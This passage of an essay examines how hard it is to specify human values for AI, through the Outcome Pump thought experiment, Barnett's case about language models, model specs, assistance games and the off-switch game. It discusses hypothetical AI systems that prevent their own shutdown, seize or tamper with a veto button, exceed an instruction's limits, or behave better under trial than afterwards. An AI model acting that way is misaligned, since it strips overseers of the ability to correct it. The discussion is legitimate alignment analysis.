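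For most of evolutionary history, no brain could reason this way. An animal can't foresee that eating fat in the autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in the spring. Evolution produced brains that find fat and sugar immediately rewarding, and animals learned where to get them. Other rewards evolved for building nests, helping siblings, forming alliances and having sex. When our ancestors became able to plan ahead, they planned how to get these rewards, knowing nothing about genes. People later invented cookies, which supply fat and sugar whether or not the body needs them, and condoms, which let people have sex without reproducing.

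This weakens Dmytry's inference from simple origins to simple morals. Selection follows a simple rule, but the creatures it produced didn't adopt that rule as their goal. They developed many drives, each for something that once correlated with having descendants.

William Frankena's textbook *Ethics*, which Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) cites, lists things that people have thought good in themselves, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, justice, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. Tasty food isn't listed separately and would count as a pleasure, but the other entries are hard to reduce to pleasure. For example, most people would be upset to learn that an old friend had only been pretending to like them, however pleasant their evenings together were. A hedonist can still reply that people value honest friends only because honesty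 tends to bring pleasure in the end, so the list is good evidence, but not proof, that people have many separate values.

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) goes further and argues that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morals reliably and in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". He thinks that some omissions ruin everything. This doesn't follow from human values being complex, since forgetting one of a hundred separate values might lose only about a hundredth of the worth. But an AI that had every human value except the dislike of monotony might find the best possible experience and repeat it forever, so that each person ate the same superb dinner again and again. If the goal left out consciousness, there might be nobody to experience anything.

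*In Praise of Boredom*, another of his essays, ranks sympathy, boredom and consciousness highest among the values whose loss would destroy most of the future's potential value. Even boredom is hard to specify, since nobody wants to get bored with breathing. Taste in food isn't in the top three. A future with sympathy, variety, consciousness and bad food would be worse than one with good food, but few people would call it worthless. The fragility argument therefore supports cousin_it's point about food less than it might seem to.

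### Adding and multiplying

Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, accepted that human values are complex but denied that they must lead to a complex future. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome* imagines an alien that has all the values of a typical human but also wants, above all, to fill the universe with orgasmium, which is matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While that is out of reach, the alien behaves much like anyone else. If it passes all its values on to a superintelligence, the universe becomes very simple, even though the alien's values are at least as complex as ours.

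Humans may resemble the alien more than they think. Most of their desires are easy to satisfy. For example, someone who owns a galaxy can't eat much more than someone who owns a flat. If only a few human values take ever more resources to satisfy, those few will shape most of the future, and a superintelligence with only those values might secure nearly everything people want. Wei Dai was unsure whether human values are like this but thought the idea worth investigating.

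The result depends on his assumption that values add up. Suppose good food for everyone is worth 100 points and each of 100 billion settled stars is worth 1 point. Leaving food out of the goal loses a billionth of the total if the two values add, but all of it if they multiply. Adding them also gives an almost perfect score to a galaxy in which nobody has anything decent to eat, and anyone who finds that absurd probably doesn't believe that values just add.

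Moorhouse and MacAskill think multiplication may describe the future better. They point to people whose lives go well except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose overall wellbeing may be closer to that of an average life than to that of the best lives. Their toy model scores a future on several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and multiplies the scores. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03, a future better than three quarters of the others scores 0.034, and one better than 99.9% scores 0.48.

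If the same five scores are averaged instead of multiplied, about 69% of futures reach at least half the score of the future at the 99.9th percentile, compared with fewer than 2% when they are multiplied. These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows how many factors there are or whether they are independent. But they show how much the result depends on whether the scores are multiplied or averaged, a choice that is left unstated in many arguments about fragility.

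### Would the complexity survive reflection?

In 2011 Wei Dai separately argued against the claim that human values are complex. *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why people have many drives, but if a person's real values are those they would hold in reflective equilibrium, many of those drives may be mere behaviour.

cousin_it, who a year later would raise the cues for tasty food, asked whether Wei Dai would really give up boredom. He said that he might. He sometimes wished he got bored less easily, and when he asked himself why he wanted a future full of challenges, the only reason he could find was that it would make him look like someone who enjoys a challenge. He didn't want to base his values on that. In his view reflection doesn't start from a full set of values and discard some. People have to build their values out of their intuitions, and they need a reason for each one they put in.

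cousin_it replied that the result would then depend heavily on the starting point, and tried a humbler example. Suppose he asks an AI for a cheeseburger, and wants it made without wrecking the world or killing the neighbour's dog for meat. Surely the AI would need to know a great deal about people? Wei Dai suggested a goal that penalises any significant effect outside a certain area, apart from the delivery of one cheeseburger. That might protect the dog next door, though it wouldn't help anyone inside the area, and it leaves "significant" undefined. He added that what he really wants might be simpler than the instructions for doing one particular job without side effects.

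Other commenters gave two good reasons to doubt that reflection would lead to a simple answer. The first is that brains hold an enormous amount of accidental detail, so it would take strong evidence to show that everything in them that matters comes down to a short rule. One commenter compared such a result to finding all the air in a room gathered in one corner. The second is that even the theories considered simple aren't short when written out. Anyone specifying a goal of maximising happiness must decide what counts as a happy being, whether two identical copies count twice, whether to maximise the total or the average, and what to do if the universe is infinite. They must also decide whether a program becomes ten times happier when someone stores a bigger number in its memory. Hibbard's one-line goal leaves all of this to the recogniser.

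Wei Dai's argument still shows that evolutionary history can't settle whether only happiness matters. If someone sincerely concludes after long reflection that it does, the story about fat and sugar doesn't prove them wrong. But designers who don't yet know the result of such reflection can't write it into a machine, even if it is short.

### How close is close enough?

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, questioned both claims in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She observed that in the usual examples, a person writes down what matters and forgets something large, such as consciousness. A machine that learned from many examples of people flourishing would probably come much closer to capturing what matters. Grace compared this with drawing faces, where someone who describes a face in words may leave out the nostrils, but a program trained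 on photographs produces something that looks like a face.

She also doubted that every gap between the AI's goal and true human values would destroy everything of value. Suppose the AI's goal scores every possible world to within ε of its true value, and the AI picks the world with the highest score. It may overrate that world by up to ε and underrate the truly best world by up to ε, so the world it picks is at most 2ε worse than the best. A goal that is only slightly wrong everywhere therefore does little harm. Disaster requires a goal that badly misjudges some world and an AI that can bring that world about. Hibbard's recogniser could lead to such a goal if it were accurate about the faces it learned from but badly wrong about molecular smileys.

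One reader of Grace's post made a similar point by asking what "close" means. Two goals that seem almost identical to a person may be far apart in a machine's representation of the world, and nobody knows how to write down the human sense of distance. This is a serious gap in Grace's argument. Language models have learned much more about human values than any recogniser of 2001 could, but good results on familiar examples don't guarantee a small ε on everything an AI could build.

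Grace put more weight on what happens afterwards. If an AI suddenly takes over the world, its mistakes may be permanent. If AI systems gradually become a large part of the economy, and people can still modify and replace them, the outcome depends on whether people correct the mistakes faster than the systems gain influence. Laws and social pressure already restrain companies and political processes whose aims differ from most people's. On this view, fragility depends on the whole situation, not just the goal. A flawed goal does less damage in a system that doesn't push it to extremes, and even less in one that asks people before doing anything irreversible. Asking first is close to what Dmytry wanted from an AI that lets people decide.

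### How small the target is

Dmytry was talking about food and looks. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider an easygoing liberal who would extend Dmytry's answer to almost everything, and who mainly cares that people get to live the lives they want. In the future they describe to suit this person, which they call common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it. They are very happy, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, and able to choose among many cultures. War has ended, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer.

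Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that even this future could fall far short of what was possible. They define the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. By their measure, a future has half the value of the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and extinction.

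Most ways of valuing the future turn out to be hard to please by this standard:

- If value grows in proportion to resources, a civilisation that stays in the Milky Way gets about one part in 20 billion of what it could have had, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A civilisation that settled them all would still have to put most of them to nearly the best possible use.
- If there is a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, humanity's contribution is probably such a small part of the total that value still grows almost in proportion to resources.
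- If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, and good and bad things count separately, a tiny proportion of bad things spread over billions of galaxies is enough to spoil the result.
- If the good and bad things cancel out before the ceiling applies, the target becomes wide. But then a million galaxies of misery, a million galaxies of joy and a single happy solar system add up to a mostly great future, which is hard to believe.

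Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that people should reject many seemingly wonderful futures, even if guaranteed, in favor of a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction. Their claim is also weaker than Yudkowsky's. He wrote of futures with almost nothing of worth in them, whereas a future can miss half of the best feasible value and still delight everyone who lives in it. In one of their examples, the same common-sense utopia has 0.0001 of the best feasible value on a view where value has no ceiling, and 0.8 on views where it has one.

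Some of the errors they list would go unnoticed by people who had everything they wanted. People might engineer their own preferences, or their children's, until mediocre circumstances satisfied them. They might own conscious digital minds as they now own software, and treat them far worse than they should. Or they might give those minds the vote. Digital populations can grow faster than human ones, so the new voters would soon be a large majority. That would be a catastrophe if human values have some special importance. An AI whose goal was to let people decide would have to settle whether these minds were people before it could count any choices.

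## Carrying out stated wishes: the Outcome Pump and language models

The simplest way to let people decide is to do what they ask. A machine that does this needs no list of tastes or theory of the good life, because people tell it what they want for dinner. It also seems to avoid the problem of recognising people, since it can obey whoever gives the orders. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that gives its owner exactly what they ask for, and used it to argue that a request contains very little of what the person wants.

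### A wish at a fire

The device, which he called the Outcome Pump, contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If the owner sets it to reset unless a tossed coin lands heads, the owner will see heads. The pump has no mind and can't break the laws of physics. If someone asks for something too unlikely, the mechanism fails before the outcome can happen.

The owner can also give each outcome its own chance of a reset. If the pump resets 99% of the time after heads and 1% of the time after tails, a fair coin comes up tails 99 times as often as heads. In general, an outcome's final odds are its ordinary odds multiplied by the chance that the pump doesn't reset after it. The rule that sets the reset chances works much like a utility function, since it makes high-scoring outcomes more likely.

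Suppose the owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and his elderly mother is inside. The pump doesn't understand English, but it has a 3D scanner and pattern-matching software. He holds up a photo of her head and shoulders, has the software extend the match to the rest of her body, and tells the pump to favour outcomes in which that body is far from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

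The pump has an Emergency Regret Button for such occasions. Pressing it makes a reset almost certain, so the pump should avoid anything that would upset the owner enough to press it. But as he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills him. The pump avoids only button presses, and killing the owner prevents a press just as satisfying him would. A veto like this protects people only if the machine can't stop them from using it.

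The pump correctly identifies the mother's body. But a corpse matches the photo about as well as a living woman does, and nothing in the wish required her to be alive. So recognising people, which cousin_it said an AI must do, has to involve more than finding the right body.

### Adding clauses

The owner could forbid outcomes that scatter the building over a wide area, but then his mother might fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to word wishes so carefully that no genie could twist them. It defines the mother as the woman who gave birth to the speaker and shares half his genes. It rules out exploding the building, making the walls crumble so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting until the fire is over for someone to carry out the body, but it still doesn't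 mention burns.

The speaker can always add another clause to the wish, because each clause records a judgment that the speaker reached by other means. People reject a plan to blow up a building with their mother inside because they look ahead and see that she would die, not because they have memorized a rule against it. A list of forbidden plans copies the results of this reasoning without the reasoning, so it covers only the plans that somebody thought of. Yudkowsky compares writing such a list to programming a calculator by typing in sums one at a time. A table of sums for the whole numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and a table for the numbers below 1,000 needs a million, but a rule for addition fits in a few lines.

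People are also bad at anticipating plans they would hate. Some early biologists expected that animals would evolve to breed less if selection favoured small groups. When experimenters set up such selection in a laboratory, the animals instead evolved to eat one another, particularly immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have chosen.

Adding that the mother must survive wouldn't be enough. The owner would also want her not to be burned, and would rather she were rescued by a firefighter than by a giant purple monster, though he would accept the monster over her death. He would probably accept the death of the family dog to save her. He might hesitate to sacrifice a convicted murderer or every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and his answer might change if she had only eighteen months to live anyway. Any of these preferences could decide whether a particular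 rescue was good, and he can't know in advance which will. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

### How hard the pump pushes

One reader objected that rescues from burning buildings are far more common than explosions that hurl people out of them, so a moderate pump should usually produce a rescue. An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that firefighters carry the mother 30 metres from the centre, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 100 metres. Otherwise she stays inside, 5 metres from the centre. The pump's chance of letting a history stand could grow in proportion to her distance, or to some power of it.

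| The chance grows with | She stays inside | Firefighters carry her out | The explosion throws her out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60% | 40% | 0.001% |
| Distance cubed | 4% | 96% | 0.04% |
| Distance to the 10th power | under 0.001% | 37% | 63% |
| Distance to the 20th power | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | over 99.99% |

The wish is equally bad in every row. With a moderate push, the pump nearly always saves her, because the ordinary ways of leaving a building meet the requirements the wish left out. With a hard push, the pump picks whatever scores highest instead of an ordinary way out. So Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong for weak machines, although he exempts genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent". A gentle pump is useful only when a good outcome is already fairly likely. It could help with a rescue, but not with a disease that nobody knows how to cure.

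### Keeping people around to give orders

Later in 2007, a reader made a suggestion very like Dmytry's to Yudkowsky in the comments under *Fake Utility Functions* (Yudkowsky, 2007). In that essay, Yudkowsky argues against giving a superintelligence a simple goal. He warns about leaving out one value, people's wish to control their own lives and achieve their own goals. A machine that gave people everything else would produce the world of Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, which he calls one of the oldest dystopias.

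The reader asked whether Yudkowsky's series of essays was leading to the conclusion that plenty of people should stay around, unaltered, to keep instructing the machine. Yudkowsky answered that he had no grand conclusion planned, and that spoken instructions "would hardly suffice to make it safe" if a powerful AI did not already know what people wanted.

A later instruction can correct an earlier one only if the damage is reversible and someone is still there to give it. The owner at the fire had about a second to correct the Outcome Pump, whereas a diner has all evening and can send back the soup. This favours the reader's suggestion when the machine is slow and limited, and Yudkowsky's answer when it is fast and powerful.

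Another commenter asked why a machine couldn't work for people the way a subordinate works for a boss. The subordinate has only a rough idea of what the boss wants and asks when in doubt, and both adjust how much they talk, act and check according to how unsure they are. Most human work gets done this way. But a machine with no idea of what people care about wouldn't know when to ask. An assistant who asks before throwing out a box of old letters already knows that people can be attached to letters.

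A third commenter argued that the genie needs only one goal, which is to interpret instructions correctly. It would then look for ambiguities and resolve them by asking or by research, without needing a complete morality loaded in advance. Others replied that interpreting instructions correctly is hugely complex. To understand what a speaker means, beyond the literal meaning of the words, the genie has to model the speaker's state of mind, which one critic thought was harder than understanding morality. The third commenter answered that people can follow social rules they don't agree with, so an AI could understand a morality without holding it.

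The commenter is proposing definition by reference, in which the goal refers to what the speaker means. The critics are right that working out that meaning takes a lot of knowledge, but the goal needn't contain that knowledge. It could still be short, provided that somebody can get a machine to adopt it.

### What "make me a nice dinner" leaves out

*Value is complex and fragile*, which retells the story of the pump, introduces it with a cake. A mind without human common sense would need to hear that the recipe doesn't call for squid, gamma radiation or Toyotas. A request for dinner leaves at least as much unsaid:

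- who is eating, at what time, and how hungry they are
- whether anyone has an allergy, a religious rule about food or a medical diet
- that the food should be safe to eat
- that the cook shouldn't steal the ingredients, spend the rent on truffles or fry the goldfish
- that the chicken in the fridge is for tomorrow's guests
- that the kitchen should still be usable afterwards
- that the cook should answer truthfully when someone asks what is in the sauce
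- what everybody had yesterday
- whether "nice" means comforting, impressive or healthy
- whether the diner would like to choose from a few dishes or have a surprise

Nearly everyone would agree about the goldfish, so a machine can learn that from other people. Only the household knows about the allergy and the chicken. The diner may not have decided what "nice" means tonight, and might not until they see a menu, so there may not be an answer to look up yet.

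A commenter under *Fake Utility Functions* suggested shortening the list to the values that matter more to the wisher than the wish itself. If someone wants ice cream but cares more about staying slim, the genie has to take account of the slimness but can ignore preferences that matter less than the ice cream. Unfortunately, the list would still be long for a request like dinner, because most of what people care about matters more to them than dinner. Limiting the cook helps more, since a cook with a small kitchen and £20 can't do much harm to most of those values even by ignoring them.

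Asking the right questions also helps. Suppose the request leaves 30 independent yes-or-no matters open, so that 2³⁰, or about a billion, different dinners fit the words. Suppose 25 of these matters are common sense, and the cook gets each one right 99.9% of the time. The other five are personal, and the cook guesses each correctly 70% of the time. The cook then gets everything right in only 16% of dinners. If the cook asks about the five personal matters, the figure rises to 97.5%, and the diner has to say only five words. But five questions picked at random from the 30 would, on average, include fewer than one of the personal ones. The cook therefore needs common sense to avoid wasting the diner's time on questions with obvious answers.

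### Language models fill in the common sense

Language models supply most of the common sense on that list without being told to, and developers did not have to write it as explicit rules. If someone asks for a nice dinner, a current model will suggest ordinary food in sensible quantities and may well ask about allergies.

"Make me a nice dinner" is 21 characters long, or 168 bits at eight bits per character. It describes a dinner fairly well if a language model interprets it, but the Outcome Pump could do nothing with it. The language model is billions of bits long, and the request can be short only because somebody has already stored the rest of the information in the model.

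Models have less to offer on personal matters. The recipe test of GPT-4o measured only the average diner's taste, and a person's own ratings helped specialised models much more with artworks than with faces. None of this work tested the strongest models of 2026 on one person's dinners. But even a better model can't deduce an allergy that nobody has mentioned, so to get dinner right, a machine still has to let people tell it things.

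### Barnett's argument

Researchers noticed some time ago that machines can learn things nobody can write down. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* summarises the point that developers can't state precisely how to recognise a face or fly a helicopter, but can train systems to do both. Garfinkel asked why human preferences should be different.

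Matthew Barnett made the case in more detail in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. He aimed it at three people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation: Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. They had treated specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones as a major problem. Barnett thought GPT-4 was well on the way to solving it. He said the model gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and did what he meant even when he worded a request loosely. He expected that developers would soon be able to show such a model an outcome, ask whether it was good, and use its answers as an adequate human value function.

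Barnett claims that one part of the problem, writing down what to aim for, has turned out easier than MIRI suggested. He was impressed that GPT-4 would state its judgments openly, where people could read and use them, because an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or keep quiet. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about what is good, and he asks readers not to conclude from his essay that MIRI expected AI to be ignorant of human values.

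As evidence of what MIRI had suggested, Barnett cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used the cartoon *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this pretty realistic for fiction about AI, and explained that Mickey's objective had left out other things Mickey cared about. Barnett also quotes a 2010 exchange in which somebody remarked that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If AI learns to understand English only just before it becomes superintelligent, that ability arrives too late to help anyone specify a goal. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

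Barnett adds that a value function only has to be about as good as a person's judgment. In the story of the fire, all the missing information is in the owner's head, since it is what he would say about each outcome. His judgment as an ordinary son would have been enough to veto the explosion.

### The reply: knowing and aiming

MIRI's side replies that nobody there doubted a powerful AI would know what people want, only that anyone could make it aim at that. In May 2024 Yudkowsky put a note above the story of the fire, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as a claim that superintelligences would struggle to understand or predict human values. He says the story is about the algorithmic complexity of those values. That point concerns how much a designer has to get an AI to want, not what the AI could work out for itself.

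The written record supports him on this. In its 2017 research agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, MIRI warned that a system clever enough to figure out the intended goals might still not pursue them. Its example was that people keep using contraception after learning what natural selection "intended" sex for. But MIRI also called it implausible, if not impossible, to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. So MIRI did see specification as difficult, but it proposed that machines learn values from data, which is roughly what language models have done.

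Soares doubted that answering ethical questions was the relevant skill, even if a model knows what to do when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He argued that the hard part is identifying something that stays good when a very powerful system pursues it as far as it can, and that people's verdicts on everyday dilemmas don't contain that information. An AI could produce an outcome that looked wonderful to its judges but wasn't. Barnett answered that ordinary people can tell what is worth pursuing, and that GPT-4 could nearly do it as well. Soares replied that people can't do it either, at least not directly or in a form that a superintelligence could safely use.

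In the same discussion, Soares took a view surprisingly close to Dmytry's. His best guess was that indirection is the right general answer to the difficulty of describing what is good, though serious problems remain in the details. He would also rather refer a superintelligence to careful people than to a language model's picture of them, because small flaws in the picture could lead to large differences in the result. The picture has the same weakness as a copied telephone directory, and it would contain errors from the start.

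Yudkowsky asked how to connect a value function to an AI, given that the function must physically exist somewhere. If it is a person who presses a button, a powerful AI could drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful. He thought judging work was easier than producing it, and he expected people to stay in control with the help of monitoring tools that have no goals of their own.

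Some of this quarrel is about who said what, and readers of the old essays still disagree. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no single text for a critic to answer. The more important disagreement is about what can be inferred from good behaviour on everyday requests. Barnett is right that language models don't treat requests as the broom did, and people who expected any general AI to behave that way should change their minds. But the requests that GPT-4 handled in 2023 resemble the upper rows of the table about the fire, where ordinary human behaviour supplies what the request leaves out, so its success with them is little evidence about the bottom row.

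### What developers tell their models

Because models understand English, their developers now describe in English how they should behave. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells a model to raise a concern briefly when a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, and then to respect the user's decision. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude asks Claude to respect people's right to decide matters within their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. A diner with high blood pressure who asks for a salty stew recipe should get it, perhaps after a short warning.

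This puts Dmytry's rule into practice, but the constitution adds much more. It also asks Claude to consider what the person wants right now, the deeper aim behind the request, the standards they would expect without mentioning them, and their long-term wellbeing. It forbids a few things no matter who asks, such as help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) divided OpenAI's rules into 46 statements and an earlier Anthropic constitution, from 2023, into 49. The statements range from political manipulation to how long an apology should be.

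The documents also specify, by role, whom the model should obey. OpenAI's rules rank the company first, then the businesses that build products on the model, then the users. Text that the model comes across on a web page has no authority of its own. To apply this ranking, the model only has to keep track of where each message came from; it doesn't have to recognise a human being. A child on a parent's account therefore counts as the user, unless something in the conversation reveals that the person typing is a child.

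To test whether models follow such rules, Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write test requests and chose 20 for each statement. They had each developer's model answer the requests and judge its own answers. By this measure, Anthropic's models followed their developer's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. These figures don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because the researchers chose requests to draw out both good and bad answers. The models tested are also old now.

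OpenAI wanted its models to help prevent imminent harm without posing as experts, so one of its rules called for a disclaimer and generic safety advice. Most models scored badly on this rule. When the researchers read the judging models' explanations, they found a case in which models had lost marks for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. The judging models had applied the rule's wording and missed its purpose, a failure Yudkowsky would recognise. OpenAI could add an exception for CPR, but it would also have to anticipate other cases like it.

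### Staying within an instruction

A machine could also understand a limit and still go beyond it. Suppose a robot cook is told to "use what's in the fridge" and takes the neighbour's cream. A clearer instruction would help if the robot had misread the first one, but not if it had understood and was aiming for the best possible sauce.

A robot that knows the limit and ignores it would be a small example of what MIRI's side says it has always worried about. Its owners might still find the fault in a trial and keep the robot out of the kitchen, as Barnett would hope, unless it behaved better during the trial than afterwards.

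## Learning tastes from behaviour: assistance games

Diners give evidence of what they want through their instructions, but also when they order the fish, add salt or leave half the plate. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their choices suggest they want. A machine could aim to give a diner a dinner they like without anyone writing the diner's tastes into its goal. It would have to learn from both kinds of preference which dinners those are.

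*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made this idea precise. It started from inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from their behaviour. A robot that watches people in the morning will infer that they want coffee. Its goal should then be for them to have coffee, not to have coffee itself. Silent watching is also a poor way to learn. Someone making coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare coffee is, but may stop to explain if they know it is learning.

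### The game and its parts

Their solution is a game for two players, a human and a robot, who receive exactly the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game, and its formal definition has these parts:

| Part | Meaning | For a robot cook |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the world | What is in the fridge, in the pans and on the plates |
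| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | The actions open to the human and to the robot | The diner can order, eat or send food back; the cook can cook, ask or wait |
| T | The chance of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The chance that the soup burns |
| Θ | The possible values of θ, which only the human sees | Every set of tastes the diner might have |
| R | The reward, calculated from the state, both actions and θ | How good the dinner is for someone with those tastes |
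| P₀ | The chance of each starting state and each θ, which both players know | How common each set of tastes is |
| γ | A number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards | How much less tomorrow's dinner counts than today's |

On each turn both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot then revises its probabilities for θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and these probabilities, so the robot doesn't need to remember earlier turns.

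In their worked example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so that she very slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The robot concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values the two about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

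So even a cooperative person's behaviour doesn't simply show their tastes, and a robot can go wrong by misjudging whether the person is teaching it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) shows that, in any game with a shared reward, the human and robot do better when the robot mistakes teaching for ordinary work than when it mistakes ordinary work for teaching.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the 2016 paper, later presented the approach to general readers as three principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, it should start out unsure what they are, and it should treat people's behaviour as the ultimate source of information about those preferences. In the game, these principles correspond, in order, to the shared reward, the hidden θ, and the human's actions, which the robot learns from.

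### What the designers still have to write

The definition doesn't mention that people like sweet things. "Every ranking of 100 dishes" is a short description of Θ, and the machine learns the 525 bits that pick out one diner's ranking from the diner, after it has left the factory. This is definition by reference, which Dmytry needed in 2012.

The designers still have to list the possible rewards and say how likely each one is. They also need a model of how people choose, because a clean plate is evidence about taste only if people tend to finish what they like. The definition of an assistance game assumes that the human has already been identified. In an experiment, the researchers do this by giving someone a keyboard, but a machine that moves among strangers has to work out for itself which objects are people.

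A common model of choice makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU), where U is how much the person values the option and β is how reliably they choose well. If β is 0, people choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost always take the best option. With β = 1, someone choosing between cake and fruit who values cake 2 units more takes the cake 88% of the time. In experiments with a simulated teacher, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot learned best when it assumed the human was fairly reliable but not perfect. A robot learns nothing from choices it assumes are random. It also learns less if it assumes they are perfect, because strong and weak preferences would then lead to the same choice.

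### When the cook stops asking

Suppose a robot cook scores 10 points for serving a dish the diner likes and 0 for any other dish, and loses 1 point for asking a question, because that interrupts the diner's evening. The cook thinks there is a 60% chance that the diner would like curry. Serving curry without asking scores 6 on average. Asking scores 9, since the cook then serves the right dish but loses a point for the question. So it asks, though nobody gave it a rule about asking. If it were 95% confident, serving curry without asking would score 9.5 on average and asking would still score 9, so it would not ask. The two options score the same at 90% confidence.

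This is sensible behaviour if the 95% is justified, but the cook calculates that figure from its own model of people. Suppose it starts at 60% and, before asking anything, sees the diner finish two plates of curry at a friend's house. It assumes that people finish a dish they like 90% of the time and one they dislike 30% of the time, so each clean plate triples the odds that the diner likes curry. After two plates the cook is 93% sure and no longer asks. If the diner was only being polite, the clean plates are no evidence of taste and the chance is still 60%. The cook then expects an average of 9.3 from such dinners but gets an average of 6.

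The same arithmetic can give a robot a reason to accept an off switch. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Say the cook thinks there is a 60% chance that anchovies would improve the sauce by 10 and a 40% chance that they would spoil it by 10. Adding them without asking is worth 2 on average, and leaving them out is worth 0. If the cook asks first, and the diner objects only if the anchovies would spoil the sauce, the expected value is 6. If asking does no harm, a veto by someone who knows their own tastes never lowers the expected reward, and raises it whenever the robot's preferred choice might be wrong.

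*The Off-Switch Game* derives this incentive from two assumptions, that the human is somewhat rational and that the robot is unsure what the human wants. Suppose the diner answers wrongly one time in five. A cook who is 60% confident that the diner wants anchovies still does better by keeping the diner's veto, expecting 4 from consulting the diner and 2 from adding the anchovies unasked. At 95% confidence, the cook does better by not asking, expecting 9 rather than 7.5.

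### Fully updated deference

Researchers at MIRI think uncertainty is a poor basis for an off switch. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains their objection and quotes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

A robot cook lets the diner interrupt because the diner knows something it doesn't. But it can do better than obeying by staying in control, finding out what the diner knows, and then cooking whatever scores highest. Once it has learned everything that is worth the effort to learn, a shout of "stop" gives it no new information, so it has no reason to stop. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

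If the cook has learned the diner's tastes correctly, the diner has little reason to shout. But the cook's list of possible tastes may leave out the true one. Suppose the cook considers only two possibilities, that the diner wants curry and that the diner wants pie, when the diner is fasting before an operation. The cook assumes that people refuse a dish they want 10% of the time and a dish they don't want 90% of the time. The diner refuses ten curries and ten pies. Each theory explains half of the refusals well and the other half badly, so the cook is back at even odds. It still expects 5 from serving either dish and 0 from serving nothing. No number of refusals can teach the cook about the fast, because it gave that possibility a probability of zero at the start.

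In MIRI's example, the AI becomes certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. Russell answered that this could happen only if the AI started out giving every other kind of preference zero probability, and that nobody should build it that way. In his view, an AI that starts with a broad range of possibilities will act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He also thought the AI's list of possible preferences could be slightly wrong without much harm. If the list lacks people's true preferences but contains something 0.1% different, people still get at least 99.9% of the value, probably far more than they could achieve without help. Finally, he argued that an AI would have no reason to bypass its off switch just to keep observing people unless it was certain that doing so was harmless, in which case nobody need object.

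Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen well before it is certain, as with the cook who stops at 90%. A more intelligent machine could foresee this and so would have a reason to protect itself in advance. He also rejected the 0.1% figure as too hopeful. MIRI thought that any learning rule anyone can now state would settle on something far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce an AI that does the right thing, rather than one that lets people switch it off.

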